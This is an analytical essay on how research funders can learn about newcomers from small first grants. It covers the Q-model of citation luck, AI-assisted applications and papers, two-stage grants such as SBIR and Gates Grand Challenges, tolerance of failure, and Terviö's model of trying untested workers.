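*S = Q × p*

*S* is the impact of one work, measured for a scientific paper by its citations in the first ten years. *Q* belongs to the person and stays the same throughout a career. *p* is luck, which the model draws anew for each work from a distribution shared by everyone in the field. One big success is therefore not enough for a high *Q*. Michael Curtiz directed *Casablanca*, but none of his other films had outstanding impact, and his *Q* is 4.8, compared with 1,719 for Christopher Nolan.

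Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log *S* = log *Q* + log *p*. Because luck is independent of the person in this model, the variances also add. Luck accounts for 51.7% of the variation in theoretical computer science and 55.5% in astronomy, the lowest and highest figures that Janosov and colleagues highlight among the sciences. Persistent quality accounts for the rest, so the reliability of a single paper, *r*, is about 0.48 in theoretical computer science and 0.45 in astronomy.

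A reliability of 0.48 means a funder should expect a researcher's next result to be closer to average than the first. If someone's first paper gets ten times as many citations as a typical paper, the best guess for the next is about three times as many as a typical paper (10 to the power 0.48). If two researchers each write two papers, the one with the better first paper will also write the better second paper about 66% of the time.

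### What a second and third project add

More projects make the estimate more reliable because luck partly cancels out and persistent quality does not. Set the total variance of one result to 1, so that persistent quality contributes *r* and luck contributes 1 − *r*. In the average of *n* results from the same person, persistent quality still contributes *r*, but independent luck contributes only (1 − *r*)/*n*. The reliability of the average is the first part divided by the sum of the two:

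*r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to work out how long a test needs to be. The table applies it to theoretical computer science, where *r* is 0.483.

| Number of works | Reliability | Expected citations of the next work, if each so far had 10 times the typical number | Chance that the person with the better average really has the higher *Q* |
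|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 3.0 times typical | 74% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 4.5 times typical | 80% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 5.5 times typical | 83% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 6.7 times typical | 86% |

A funder learns more about a researcher from the first project than from any later one. The expected change in the funder's estimate grows with the square root of reliability, so one project produces 70% of the change that perfect knowledge would, and a second raises this to 81%.

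The formula assumes that luck is independent across results. But three papers from one grant usually share an idea and a dataset, and often a group of co-authors, so their luck is correlated. If, for illustration, 0.20 of the 0.517 luck variance were common to all papers from the same project, five of those papers would have a reliability of 0.65, about the same as two papers from separate projects. Adding more papers from that project could never raise the reliability above 0.71.

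### From careers to grants

Nobody has measured the reliability of a six-month grant this way, and the figure for published papers could be wrong in either direction.

The funder has to decide on a second grant long before ten-year citation counts are available, so someone has to read the work instead. Readers make mistakes, and if their errors add a quarter to the total variation, reliability falls from 0.48 to 0.39. But a careful reader can recognise a good paper that went unnoticed, and so ignore some of the luck that affects citations.

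The sample is also unusual because Janosov and colleagues included only scientists with at least ten papers, which leaves out everyone who gave up research before then. Newcomers probably vary more than these scientists do, since some newcomers will never finish anything. Showing who finishes may be one of the more useful things a first grant does.

But funders reject the weakest applications first, so the people left are more alike than a random sample of newcomers. If this screening halves the variation in persistent quality and leaves luck unchanged, reliability falls to 0.32, and a funder needs two projects to learn what one would have shown without it.

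*Q* may reflect things like access to resources or early career steps rather than ability, and Janosov and colleagues say that later research should find out whether it does. Someone who publishes well for ten years in a rich laboratory under a famous supervisor will have a high *Q*, whatever the reason. The reason matters less if the follow-on grant keeps the researcher in the same place, but a grant to work independently might remove much of what produced the earlier results.

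The career data do not establish that a typical first grant is worth its cost as a test. In the worked example, a test broke even when a person's level had about a 28% chance of carrying over to the next project, which amounts to a correlation of 0.28 between the levels of the two projects. The Q-model's correlation of 0.48 is higher, but it is between logarithms, whereas a funder cares about the total amount of good research, and a few very large results dominate totals. In plain citation counts, the same model gives a correlation of 0.36 if the natural logarithm of citations has a variance of 1, and only 0.25 if the variance is 2. This comparison is rough because the two models have differently shaped distributions.

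### Reputation and hot streaks

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed that a pattern like the Q-model's can appear even when nobody has any talent. In his simulation, 1,000 scientists each publish 25 papers, which first receive citations at random. In each later round, new papers mostly copy citations from earlier ones, and the chance of copying a citation rises in proportion to the logarithm of its author's total citations. After 20 rounds, which represent ten years, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers in more than half of the simulations. If authorship made no difference, the chance of that would be about 0.2%.

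In this model, early luck turns into lasting reputation. A funder that backed the most cited people would see them succeed again and conclude that it had found talent, even though their research would be no better than anyone else's.

Simkin argues that citations are a poor measure of mathematical talent, noting that only 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, appear on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is missing. But fewer than 1% of mathematicians are on that list, so 6 out of 22 is far more than chance would produce, and Simkin accepts that citation cannot be completely random. His simulation shows that reputation could produce the pattern, but not how much of it reputation does produce. A funder can reduce the problem by having someone judge the work without knowing its author or citation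 count.

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) challenges a different part of the Q-model, the assumption that a person's quality never changes. In the careers of 20,040 scientists, the two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be in a random order. A model in which each person has a period of unusually good work fitted this clustering. About 90% of the scientists had at least one such streak, and most of those had only one. Streaks began at random points in a career and typically lasted 3.7 years. Scientists' papers were better cited during a streak, but they did not publish more of them.

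If this is right, a good first project is a better guide to the next two years than to the next ten. A funder that discovers someone at a random point in a 3.7-year streak can expect it to last less than two more years, and waiting a year for citations would use up much of that. A poor first project is little evidence of whether a good period is still to come.

### What a funder can observe within months

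By the end of a short grant, the funder can see whether the researcher finished something. Finishing is an easy test, but it is informative for people who have never worked without a supervisor or employer. The funder can also compare the result with the original plan and ask an expert whether anyone else would find the result useful.

How honestly someone reports their results may reveal more about them than how good the results are, because results depend partly on luck, while the researcher chooses what to report. Suppose a researcher spends four months on a method for detecting deception in language models, and it works on one model and fails on two. A careful researcher would report all three results and suggest why the method failed, while a careless or dishonest one would report only the success. The funder can often check by asking for the code and rerunning one experiment.

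The same goes for decisions about what to drop. Most first research plans are wrong somewhere, and a capable person may notice the flaw in the third week, while someone else still hasn't noticed it by the fourth month. A final report usually leaves this out because it describes the path that worked. Short dated notes written during the project show when the researcher first had doubts, what they tried next and why. Weekly updates like the ones BlueDot asks for could do this, and a mentor sees many of these decisions directly.

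Judging a researcher's decisions instead of their results should make a project more informative, because a good decision can still lead to a bad result. If this removed half of the luck and the reader made no new errors, the reliability of one project would rise from 0.48 to 0.65, the same increase as from adding a second project. But readers do make errors. They may prefer people who think as they do, or reward someone who explains failures gracefully. Hall and colleagues' finding about recommendation letters is encouraging, but those supervisors had often known the student for much longer than a short grant lasts, and nobody has shown that notes from a four-month project predict research success.

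### Applications written with AI

A well-written application used to show at least that the applicant had put effort into it. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how this changed on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for short jobs. Before large language models became common, tailoring an application letter more closely to the job, by one standard deviation, improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted who would complete the job. After language models spread, it stopped predicting this, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

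Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers could learn little about ability from the workers' other visible characteristics, which explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same website, which introduced a tool for writing application letters in April 2023. After that, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained most from the tool, so the letters became more alike. Employers paid more attention to reputation scores based on past jobs, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that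 this could favour established workers over newcomers. Research funders that react in the same way would turn away the newcomers that first grants are meant for.

AI can improve selection for some applicants. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments in which applicants for jobs or start-up investment could use ChatGPT. Employers and investors judged applicants 4–9% less accurately overall, but judged those from non-English-speaking countries more accurately. In the paper's model, the effect depends on whether AI improves the signals of experts more than those of non-experts. For applicants from non-English-speaking countries, differences in how polished their English was may have been hiding differences in expertise.

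These studies cover freelance jobs and pitches, which give an expert less to check than a research proposal does. Still, if AI makes proposals less informative, a trial project becomes more valuable by comparison, unless AI has also weakened the evidence from the project.

### Projects done with AI

AI has made research papers much easier to produce. ArXiv, the largest website where scientists post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) writes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI there was an "easily discernible, practical limit" to how fast people could produce papers. On October 1, arXiv introduced a stricter limit of two submissions per person each month, including rejected papers. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions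 to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The number of papers someone finishes during a grant is now a much weaker signal of ability than it was. A researcher who submits two papers a month, or 24 a year, hasn't been tested 24 independent times, because the same AI model may have written much of the code and text for all of them. The papers would then share its strengths and mistakes. Competent prose and working code are also weaker evidence of ability than they were. If AI lets more ordinary researchers produce a project that looks good, the rate of false positives rises and a first project becomes a much less useful test.

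Some failures are still easy to interpret. The blog Economist Writing Every Day reported that in May 2026 arXiv announced penalties for authors whose papers contain clear evidence that they did not check AI-generated text, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover comments. A funder can make the same checks in minutes, but passing them is only weak evidence that a researcher is strong. Suppose 10% of applicants are strong, and 2% of strong researchers and 20% of ordinary ones leave an invented reference in their report. Finding one lowers the chance that the researcher is strong from 10% to about 1%, while finding none raises it only to 12%.

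A funder should learn more from what the researcher adds to the machine's work. Avasthi (2026), who opposes arXiv's limit, argues that research done with AI is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. She had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, organise her complaints into a draft of her post, then argued with it and revised the parts she disagreed with. The application letters on Freelancer.com offer some support for looking at what people add. Most people sent the AI's draft almost unchanged, but the same worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer editing. One standard deviation more editing time was associated with an increase of about two-thirds of the average offer rate. Cui and colleagues cannot rule out that people edited more carefully when a job suited them.

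For a research grant, the equivalent is to ask what the researcher rejected. Someone who understood the project can explain which of the AI's suggestions were wrong, which result they distrusted and how they checked it, and what they would do if the main finding failed to replicate. The funder can ask about this in a conversation about the finished work and compare the answers with the code and notes. The North Carolina interviews that failed to predict anything were general conversations with applicants, so they are a reason for caution but didn't test this method directly.

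Forbidding AI during the trial would make little sense, because the researcher will also use it in the next project, and skill in directing it is now part of a researcher's persistent quality. Having a better model than other applicants is not part of that quality, because a researcher who did well in the spring thanks to that advantage may have lost it by the autumn, when the funder decides whether to pay for another year.

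## Deciding on the second grant

What a funder learns from a first grant is useful only if it can change what the funder pays for next. If the funder waits to decide until the researcher asks for more money, the researcher may already have taken another job. It is safer to settle, before the first payment, what the researcher will hand in, when the funder will decide, and what will happen in each case.

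### A staged scheme, step by step

Suppose the funder in the worked example gives a newcomer $20,000 for five months, starting in January. The agreement could run like this:

1. From January to April, the researcher works on the project and keeps short dated notes.
2. On April 30, the researcher hands in the results, the code and the notes.
3. During May, an expert reads the work and discusses it with the researcher.
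4. On May 31, the funder decides. If it now expects the researcher's next year of work to beat the funding bar, it makes a follow-on grant of $200,000, starting in June.
5. Otherwise it stops, and pays for a month or two while the researcher looks for a job.

The fixed date matters because a funder that is unsure will be tempted to pay for another small test instead of deciding. In the worked example, that would be a mistake whether the person passed or failed the first test. Someone who passed the first test and failed a second would still have a 21% chance of being strong and an expected output of 2.5 units per $100,000. That is above the bar of 2, so the second test could not change the decision. For someone who failed the first test, a second test would provide information worth 0.11 units but lose 0.23 units as a project. The follow-on grant would have to reach about $420,000 before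 the second test was worth funding.

Some funders of global health projects use similar rules. Grand Challenges Canada requires at least nine months of work and a final report before it invites a grantee to the next stage. According to Scaling Community of Practice's *Scaling up at GCC* (2024), it considers only grantees who have shown that their idea works and have a feasible plan for expanding it. The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges Explorations programme makes first grants of $100,000 and lets each grantee apply once for a follow-on grant.

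A funder can stop a project without giving up on the person. The Gates Foundation once paid several teams to develop vaccines that needed neither needles nor refrigeration. The teams did good scientific work, but few of the projects are on a path to development. In *How do we measure the value of Grand Challenges?*, Buchsbaum, writing as a deputy director at the foundation, blames the way it had defined the problem, which ignored regulatory and commercial barriers. The foundation would have been wrong to conclude that it shouldn't fund those scientists on another topic.

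### Two-stage grants at the US Department of Energy

The best evidence on what each stage of such a scheme achieves comes from grants to companies. The US Small Business Innovation Research programme funds research at small firms in two phases. At the Department of Energy, a first-phase award is $150,000 for about nine months of work meant to show that a technology functions. Firms that can show progress may then apply for a second-phase award of $1 million.

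Comparing winners with losers would normally be misleading, because the winners were probably better firms to begin with. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, avoided this problem by using confidential records of 7,436 applicant firms to compare those on either side of the award cut-off in competitions from 1995 to 2013. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, about ten on average, without knowing how many will win. A separate office then sets the number of awards, usually one or two. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser should therefore be much alike, apart from the award.

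A first-phase award raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%, and most of the increase came within two years. It also raised the chance that the firm ever sold a product or service from 52% to 63%. Winners filed nearly three times as many patents as losers over the next three years, or about 1.6 times as many if the calculation leaves out the firms' earlier records. The award raised the chance of venture capital by 14 percentage points for firms less than ten years old, but by only 5 for older ones.

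The second phase had almost no measurable effect, although each award was more than six times as large as a first-phase award. Howell's estimates of its effect on venture capital range from slightly negative to slightly positive, and they are too imprecise to rule out an increase of up to 12 percentage points. Even if the true effect were 12 points, a dollar spent on the first phase would have done at least five times as much to attract investors as a dollar spent on the second.

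One reason is that many of the best firms never applied. About 37% of first-phase winners did not seek a second-phase award, and 19% of those firms raised venture capital within two years of their first award. Among firms that did apply, 8% of winners and 9% of losers raised it in that time. Firms told Howell that once they had private money, the grant often wasn't worth the work of applying and reporting. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a later NBER summary of her research, Howell blames the eligibility rules. A firm was ineligible if it had changed its business strategy since the first phase or if investors owned more than half of it. These rules excluded firms that had attracted investors and firms that had learned from their first project to change course.

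A research funder could easily make the same mistake. If a follow-on grant may only continue the original plan, someone who discovers in the third month that the plan is flawed has to hide this or lose the money. The people who apply for a second grant may also be a poor sample of those who did well. For example, Bryce Cai, who left his Coefficient Giving career grant for a job at SecureBio, would not appear in a list of second grants.

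Delay adds to the problem. Firms received their second-phase money nearly two years after the first award, although the first phase was meant to last nine months. A company can sometimes survive on other income for a year, but a researcher whose only income is the grant will usually have to find a job, and strong researchers will find one fastest.

Howell suggests moving money from the second phase to the first. In 2012, the department spent $111.9 million on 111 second-phase awards and $38.3 million on 257 first-phase awards. The second-phase money could have paid for about 750 more first-phase awards. Shifting the money makes sense where venture capitalists are ready to fund the firms that succeed. In a field without such investors, abolishing follow-on grants would remove most of the first grants' value as tests, because nobody would act on the results.

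### Why the first award worked

An award could attract investors simply because the government had chosen the firm, an effect economists call certification. Howell tested for it with the officials' rankings, which investors never see. Among both winners and losers, firms that the officials ranked higher did no better later, so winning an award was not good evidence of quality. An investor who understood this would learn nothing from a firm's win, and nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists Howell interviewed said that the awards did not work as certificates.

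Howell found no sign that the award worked as plain cash, by reducing the amount that investors had to put in. If it had, the $1 million second-phase award should have had a larger effect per dollar, since large sums are the hardest to raise. This test is weaker than the one for certification because its estimates are imprecise and many firms that had already attracted investors stayed out of the second phase.

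The remaining explanation is the work that the money paid for. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a first-phase award in May 2011 to model and test its generator and mooring lines. That November it raised $1.6 million from venture investors, and its chief executive told Howell that the proof-of-concept work had helped. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), the published version of the study, also concludes that the awards are useful because they pay for prototypes, and that certification probably does not explain their effect.

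Better information can raise the number of firms that get funded even if the firms are no better than before. When investors would turn down a typical untested firm, good results can persuade them to fund it, while disappointing results don't change their decision. Suppose investors' estimates of firms follow a bell curve and only the top 10% are high enough for funding. If testing doesn't change the average estimate but increases the standard deviation by 46%, the share high enough for funding rises to 19%. The real awards probably improved some of the technologies too, so this example only illustrates how much information alone could do.

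Howell's results suggest that a funder making grants to individuals should pay for work that outsiders can inspect, and should encourage the researcher to show it to other funders and employers. They can judge a released dataset or a working experiment, but not three months of private reading, however much the researcher learned from it.

A funder's endorsement may still be worth something to a researcher, despite these results. The energy awards carried no information because the officials' rankings did not predict success. If a research funder selects better, others can learn something from its choice. Venture capitalists can also hire engineers to examine a prototype, while a small research group may have nobody who can judge a newcomer's draft and may rely on the funder's opinion. And Howell measured whether firms attracted money, not whether the department became better at choosing which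 firms to keep funding.

### How many first grants lead to a second

The Gates Foundation has run a large two-stage scheme for scientists. Its original Grand Challenges programme gave nearly half a billion dollars to about 45 large teams. Buchsbaum explained in Devex's *Gates Foundation changes strategy for global health research* that these commitments limited the foundation's ability to change course, so in 2008 it started making small grants and adding money to the promising ones. Applicants to Grand Challenges Explorations write two pages and need no preliminary data. The foundation funds about 3% of the ideas it receives. By December 2016 it had backed more than 1,228 projects, according to Emory University (2016).

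About one first grant in ten seems to have led to a follow-on grant in the early years. The Gates Foundation's *Microwaves to Treat Malaria and Gut Bacteria to Protect Against HIV*, from around the middle of 2011, reports nearly 500 first grants up to then. The foundation announced nine follow-on grants in *Grand Challenges Explorations Phase II Grants Awarded* (2010), then twelve more in July 2011 and nine in November 2011 under the same title. It announced another 15 in *Grand Challenges Explorations Round 9 Grants Awarded* (2012). The total is 45, or 9% of 500. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since the foundation may have announced others elsewhere.

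Dividing the number of follow-on grants by the number of first grants announced at the same time gives a misleading rate, because the follow-on grants go to projects from earlier rounds. In mid-2016 the Gates Foundation announced 43 first grants, and the Global Health Training Centre (2016) reported 11 follow-on grants alongside them, a ratio of about one in four. Some of the rounds in which those 11 projects had started were much larger, such as the October 2012 round, which had 94 first grants.

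A follow-on grant can be up to $1 million, ten times the size of a first grant. The worked example, in which 16% of people pass, uses the same ratio. If a tenth of the projects receive the full amount, the foundation spends as much on the second stage as on the first. The second stage is therefore large enough for the results of first grants to matter.

The rate shows how selective the foundation was, but not whether it kept the right projects. Judging that would also require following the projects it dropped. When the wider Grand Challenges programme turned ten, none of its projects had yet contributed much to saving lives, according to HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates' 'Grand Challenges'*. Harold Varmus, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who had served on the programme's founding board, asked whether it had been a success and answered, "We don't know." Buchsbaum and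 Neal (2018) say in *Great Ideas from the Next Round of Grand Challenges Explorations* that they expect a high rate of failure. That is reasonable for such projects, but it makes it harder to tell good selection from bad.

A medical research alliance in Georgia had a higher rate. Of the 358 pilot grants it made between 2007 and 2020, 82 (23%) led to 132 follow-on grants, according to *Using the payback framework to evaluate the outcomes of pilot projects*. The pilots cost $14.6 million and the later grants were worth more than $145 million, which the study presents as a return of more than ten to one. But the later grants are money spent on more research, so they are a cost. They show either that other funders found the pilot results persuasive or that the alliance had picked scientists who would have won grants anyway.

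### Why researchers play safe when a funder may stop

A staged scheme works only if the funder will refuse some researchers a second grant, and researchers who know this may choose safer work. Suppose a researcher can use a familiar method with a 60% chance of a good first result, or a new method that has a 20% chance but would be far more valuable if it worked. If only a good result earns a follow-on grant, choosing the familiar method triples the researcher's chance of being funded next year.

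Gustavo Manso argues in *Motivating Innovation* (2011) that people who expect a penalty for early failure are less willing to explore. A funder that wants exploration should therefore tolerate early failure and reward long-term success.

Playing safe also makes the test less informative, because more ordinary researchers will pass if they choose projects that almost anyone could finish. In the worked example, the test lost all its value once about 41% of ordinary applicants passed. The threat of losing funding also gives researchers a reason to make their progress look better than it is. Economists have noted this danger among entrepreneurs who need another round of investment.

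The best-known evidence for tolerance compares two funders of biomedical research, the NIH and the private Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The institute gives leading scientists larger and longer grants than the NIH does, with fewer constraints. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) found that the institute's scientists produced more papers with very high impact and more with very low impact, and changed research direction more often. These differences are consistent with their taking bigger risks.

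But the two kinds of grant differ in several ways at once, and Myers and Tham (2023) point out in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* that it is hard to say which feature made the difference. The scientists were also an elite group whom the institute already had good reason to believe in, so it would have learned little from one failed project. A funder of newcomers knows less about them at the start, so it would learn more from a failure.

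### What a promise of tolerance costs

In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) accept that tolerating failure makes people bolder once they have funding, but argue that it also changes which projects an investor is willing to fund. An investor who promises to continue after a bad first result gives up the option to abandon the project, and that option is worth most for the most experimental projects.

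In their model, a project needs money for a first stage and then for a second. The investor either keeps the right to stop after the first stage or has a reputation for tolerance that makes stopping too costly. Leaving out interest, keeping the right to stop creates more value when

*Y − B > D*

Here *Y* is the cost of the second stage, *B* is what the second stage is worth after a bad first result, and *D* is the harm to the person whose project the investor stops. The left side is the money saved by not continuing a bad project. The investor has to count this harm because people who expect it need a better offer before they will start.

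The table applies this to research grants, with invented figures. The first grant is $20,000, the follow-on grant is $200,000, and the first result has a 20% chance of being good. Being stopped costs the researcher the equivalent of $30,000. The table gives the value of the follow-on work in dollars at the funding bar, so work worth $200,000 just justifies a $200,000 grant.

| Project | Value of follow-on work after a good first result | Value after a bad first result | Net value if the funder promises to continue | Net value if the funder may stop |
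|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement to a known method | $390,000 | $190,000 | $10,000 | −$6,000 |
| Untried method | $700,000 | $50,000 | −$40,000 | $56,000 |

A funder should start the improvement to a known method only if it will tolerate a bad first result. Even after such a result, the follow-on work is worth almost its cost, so stopping would save $10,000 and do $30,000 of harm. The untried method is worth starting only if the funder is free to stop, because continuing after a bad result would waste $150,000 four times out of five.

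Tolerance also limits how many people a funder can try. With $2.2 million, a funder that always continues can start 10 such projects. One that continues only after good results expects to spend $60,000 per project, so it can start about 36.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf illustrate the point with two PhD programmes. Chicago has a reputation for cutting many students after their general exams, while MIT graduates most of the students it admits. Chicago should therefore be more willing to admit unconventional applicants and let them prove themselves. They give no admissions data for this example. They cite two early studies that found some support for the idea that tolerance of failure encourages innovation in funded projects but discourages investors from funding some projects.

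Competition can make matters worse, because if most entrepreneurs dread being stopped, investors may all promise tolerance to attract them. Someone with a radical project, who would gladly accept the risk of being stopped, then finds nobody willing to back it. Being stopped may also carry more stigma where it is rare, so a field with few investors willing to stop projects could stay that way.

### Where each argument holds

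Manso's argument is about how boldly people work once they have a grant, while Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's is about who gets one. A funder could in theory act on both by promising tolerance only to the projects that benefit from it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf assume that this is often impractical, because a funder's reputation for stopping projects, or for never stopping them, applies to everything it supports.

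Research funders can still vary their policy somewhat by stage. A newcomer's poor first project is informative and the follow-on grant is a large bet, so the funder should be ready to stop. Once a researcher has passed that stage, a single failure is less informative, and a longer commitment gives them room to try something risky. Azoulay and colleagues found signs that tolerating failure works at this later stage.

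The funder can also accept failed projects without accepting poor work. If it judges researchers by their decisions and the honesty of their reports, a well-run attempt at the new method can earn a follow-on grant even when the method fails. Researchers then have much less reason to choose safe projects, provided they believe the funder will apply this standard. Awarding one follow-on grant after an honest failure, and publishing the reasons, would probably convince them more than a promise on a website.

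The model fits grants least well in how tolerance is paid for. Entrepreneurs can give a tolerant investor a larger share of the company in exchange for security. A researcher has no share to give, so the funder bears the whole cost and has to back fewer people or safer projects. A university or government lab that doesn't need each project to cover its own costs can be tolerant and still back radical projects, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf acknowledge, but a funder that compares every grant with a funding bar is more like the investors in their model.

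Reducing the harm to a researcher whose project is stopped helps under either argument. In the table's example, each $10,000 reduction in that harm adds $8,000 to the net value of a project that the funder may stop. Exit pay alone does not add this value, because the funder loses what the researcher gains. Cheaper measures, such as early warning, an introduction to an employer or an honest reference, could be worth far more to the researcher than they cost.

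### Would longer or larger grants make researchers bolder?

Funders often hope to encourage risk-taking by giving longer grants. Myers and Tham tested this by asking 4,175 professors at about 150 leading US research universities to imagine receiving a grant. They randomly set the grant's size between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. Respondents then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make from a list of five: riskier projects, faster work, new directions, larger ongoing projects, and more accurate or reliable work.

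On average, longer grants did not make professors significantly more likely to choose riskier projects. But doubling the length of a grant increased interest in them by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. A professor who could lose their job in three years has little reason to take more risk just because a grant lasts six.

Professors put less priority on speed when grants were longer or larger. Larger grants also led more of them to expand their ongoing projects. Smaller grants seemed to encourage new directions, although this result could be due to chance. All these effects were small. Myers and Tham estimate that changing a grant's size or length by 15–30%, about as much as funders do in practice, would shift the share of researchers choosing a given strategy by one or two percentage points.

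Respondents cared much more about money than time. They would have given up only about $50,000, from grants averaging about $780,000, for an extra year to spend the money. Researchers who depended more on grants for their own salary, or whose work needed more capital, cared even less about time. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than how they work afterwards, which agrees with Howell's findings on the second phase of the energy awards.

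The survey asked about hypothetical money, so the answers had no consequences for respondents. Only 3.3% of the people who received the survey completed it, although they resembled the rest in their publications and grants, and their stated salaries mostly matched public records. Because everyone had to choose exactly two changes, the results show which priorities rose relative to others, but not whether anyone would take more risks overall.

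The larger problem with applying the survey to first grants is that all the respondents were already professors, and the smallest grant they considered was $100,000 over two years. The survey also didn't vary the chance that a funder would stop after a poor result, so it doesn't show what newcomers would do if the funder promised a second grant regardless of the first result. Its finding about tenure suggests that newcomers, who have even less security than untenured professors, would not become much bolder if a six-month grant were extended to nine months.

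## Why too few newcomers are tried and who gains from trying them

In the worked example, the funder that pays for a test also makes the follow-on grant, so it gains from what it learns. But an employer who tries out a newcomer may gain nothing, because if the newcomer turns out to be excellent, rivals can see it too, and the employer has to match their offers or lose the person. Terviö (2009) showed in *Superstars and Mediocrities* that employers in this position try too few newcomers and keep too many mediocre workers.

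### Terviö's model

In the model, nobody can tell how talented a newcomer is until that person has done the job for one period, after which every employer knows. The talent is useful only within the industry, there are more willing newcomers than jobs, and workers cannot commit to staying with the employer who discovered them.

Suppose a worker's talent is the amount they produce in each period, and every level of talent from 0 to 1 is equally common. An employer can expect a newcomer to produce 0.5. A worker with a proven talent of 0.6 is worth 0.1 more, so employers bid this worker's pay up to 0.1 above a newcomer's. If a newcomer turns out to have a talent of 0.9, rivals bid the newcomer's pay up by 0.4, and the employer who discovered the talent gains nothing from the discovery. Employers therefore consider only the current period and prefer anyone with a proven talent above 0.5 to a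 newcomer.

For the industry as a whole, a newcomer is worth more than that. A bad one leaves after one period, while a good one can stay for many. The average talent of the people at work is highest when employers keep only those above a threshold *ψ* that satisfies

*ψ − μ = T × (1 − F(ψ)) × (m(ψ) − ψ)*

- *μ* is the average talent of newcomers.
- *T* is the number of periods a worker can stay after the first.
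- *F(ψ)* is the share of newcomers below the threshold, so 1 − *F(ψ)* is the share worth keeping.
- *m(ψ)* is the average talent of those worth keeping.

The left side is the output the industry gives up now when an average newcomer replaces someone exactly at the threshold. The right side is the expected gain later, which is the number of later periods, times the chance that the newcomer is worth keeping, times the average amount by which such newcomers exceed the threshold.

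If talent is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and there are ten later periods, the equation becomes *ψ* − 0.5 = 5(1 − *ψ*)², which gives an efficient threshold of 0.77. Someone with a talent of 0.7 should therefore be replaced by an untried newcomer, despite being better than 70% of newcomers. But employers who cannot profit from their discoveries keep everyone above 0.5. One job in six then goes to a newcomer and the rest go to people with an average talent of 0.75, so the overall average is 0.71. With the efficient threshold it would be 0.77.

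The loss is larger if talent is heavy-tailed. The table also shows a case where everyone has a talent of at least 1 and the chance that a person's talent exceeds *x* is 1/*x*², again with ten later periods.

| Distribution of talent | Who stays | Share of newcomers kept | Share of jobs held by newcomers | Average talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, from 0 to 1 | Everyone above the average newcomer (0.5) | 50% | 17% | 0.71 |
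| Even, from 0 to 1 | Everyone above the efficient threshold (0.77) | 23% | 30% | 0.77 |
| Heavy-tailed | Everyone above the average newcomer (2.0) | 25% | 29% | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | Everyone above the efficient threshold (4.3) | 5% | 65% | 4.3 |

The efficient threshold raises average talent by 8% when talent is evenly distributed and by 26% when the distribution is heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, employers should try far more people and keep very few.

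Newcomers could solve the problem by paying for their own trials. In the even case, competition for jobs would raise the price of a trial to 0.27, a little over half of what an average newcomer produces in it. Employers would then prefer a newcomer to anyone below 0.77, as they should. But most newcomers don't have the money and can't make a binding promise to pay later. Terviö concludes that the problem is worst where employers know little about talent in advance and the other costs of production are high.

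A research funder using the project-only model makes the same choice as these employers. It backs any established researcher who would produce more with the money than the average newcomer, even though it may have no reason to fear that someone else will hire the people it discovers.

### Newcomers who offer to work for less

A newcomer can indirectly pay for a trial by working for less. *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) studies why so few do this on a large freelancing website. Only 17% of inexperienced applicants for data-entry jobs asked for less than the employer's stated budget. In a survey of 481 newcomers, 44% agreed that a client might take a low price as a sign of poor work.

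They were wrong about employers. Ahmed and colleagues applied for each of 703 jobs with four profiles they had created, two with no job history and two with good records. For each job, one profile of each type asked for the full budget and the other asked for 80% of it. The researchers report that employers contacted 3.4% of the newcomers who asked for the full budget and 5.3% of those who asked for less. Employers contacted the cheaper newcomers as often as established workers who asked for the full budget.

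In a second experiment, the 481 newcomers did a paid data-entry task and later received a link to another job. In the comparison group, 5.5% bid below the budget for that job, compared with 20.5% of those who had been assured that the employer would not judge them by their price. Private feedback on the first task raised the share to 14.4%, and the increase came only from people who had done better than the median. Before the feedback, fewer than 3% could correctly say which quarter of the group they belonged to for speed, accuracy and following instructions. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a typical newcomer would need to send about 200 applications, and pay $270 in application fees, to learn how employers respond to low bids.

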